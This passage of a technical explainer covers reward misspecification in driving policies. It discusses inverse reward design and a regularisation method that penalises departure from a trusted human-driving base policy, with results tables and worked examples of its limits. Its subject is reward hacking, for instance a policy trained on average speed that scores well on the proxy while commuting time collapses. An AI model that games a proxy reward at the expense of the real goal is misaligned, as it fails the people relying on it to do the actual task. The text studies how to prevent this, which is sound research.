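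A more basic limit for driving is that the method assumes the written reward leads to approximately optimal behaviour in the training environment (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). This is doubtful for the rewards that Knox and colleagues surveyed. If the crash penalty was already too low in training, the method would treat the resulting level of caution as evidence of what the designers wanted.

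*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each, and the method searches for a common goal that explains them all. For a car, the designer could write one reward for a quiet road and another for a busy street. Comparing the two could reveal that a score dilutes risk in heavy traffic, but only if the designer thought to include a busy street.

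### Staying close to a trusted driver

Laidlaw and colleagues use a *base policy*, a way of driving that people already trust, to decide how far a learner may pursue its reward. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy does. This definition fits the motorway merge well, because average speed is a good guide to travel time only while people drive normally.

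Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. If $\tilde R$ is the proxy, the learner maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time a policy spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later moments counting for less, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy improves on the base policy's proxy reward by more than the penalty, it also improves on the base policy's true reward.

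Suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp, and the correlation is 0.6. The penalty is then only 0.08 standard deviations for a policy that stops there 2% of the time, but 3.9 for one that stops there 50% of the time. Only a very large gain in average speed would offset the larger penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in the traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, with a standard model of human driving as the base policy. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, so values closer to zero are better.

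| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The penalty prevented the collapse and improved on the base policy by 84% as much as training on the true reward did. This is the most direct evidence that any of these remedies corrects a flawed driving reward. The 84% figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer would not normally know. However, the designer could estimate $r$ from recorded human driving if the recordings include travel times.

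The penalty covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its individual actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalizing actions alone left the true reward slightly below the base policy's, because small changes in dose added up to very different blood sugar levels. Qwen-Drive's repeated speed revisions under playback may have been a similar problem.

The main objection to this remedy is that it also preserves the trusted driver's faults. Suppose the base policy passes cyclists at one metre 99% of the time and at 1.5 metres otherwise. With a correlation of 0.6, a policy that always leaves 1.5 metres receives a penalty of about 8 standard deviations, the same as one that always passes in an equally rare but dangerous way. If the base policy never leaves 1.5 metres, the guarantee does not cover a policy that does.

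In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −12.26, the best policy trained with a penalty reached −10.24, and training on the true reward reached −2.65. The best policy with a penalty therefore achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

The penalty is also weak against rare dangers. If the trusted base policy has near misses in 0.01% of its driving time and a new policy has them in 0.02%, the penalty for the increase is less than 0.01 standard deviations. A slight gain in speed could outweigh that, so a new policy that drives almost exactly like the base policy could score higher despite having twice as many near misses.
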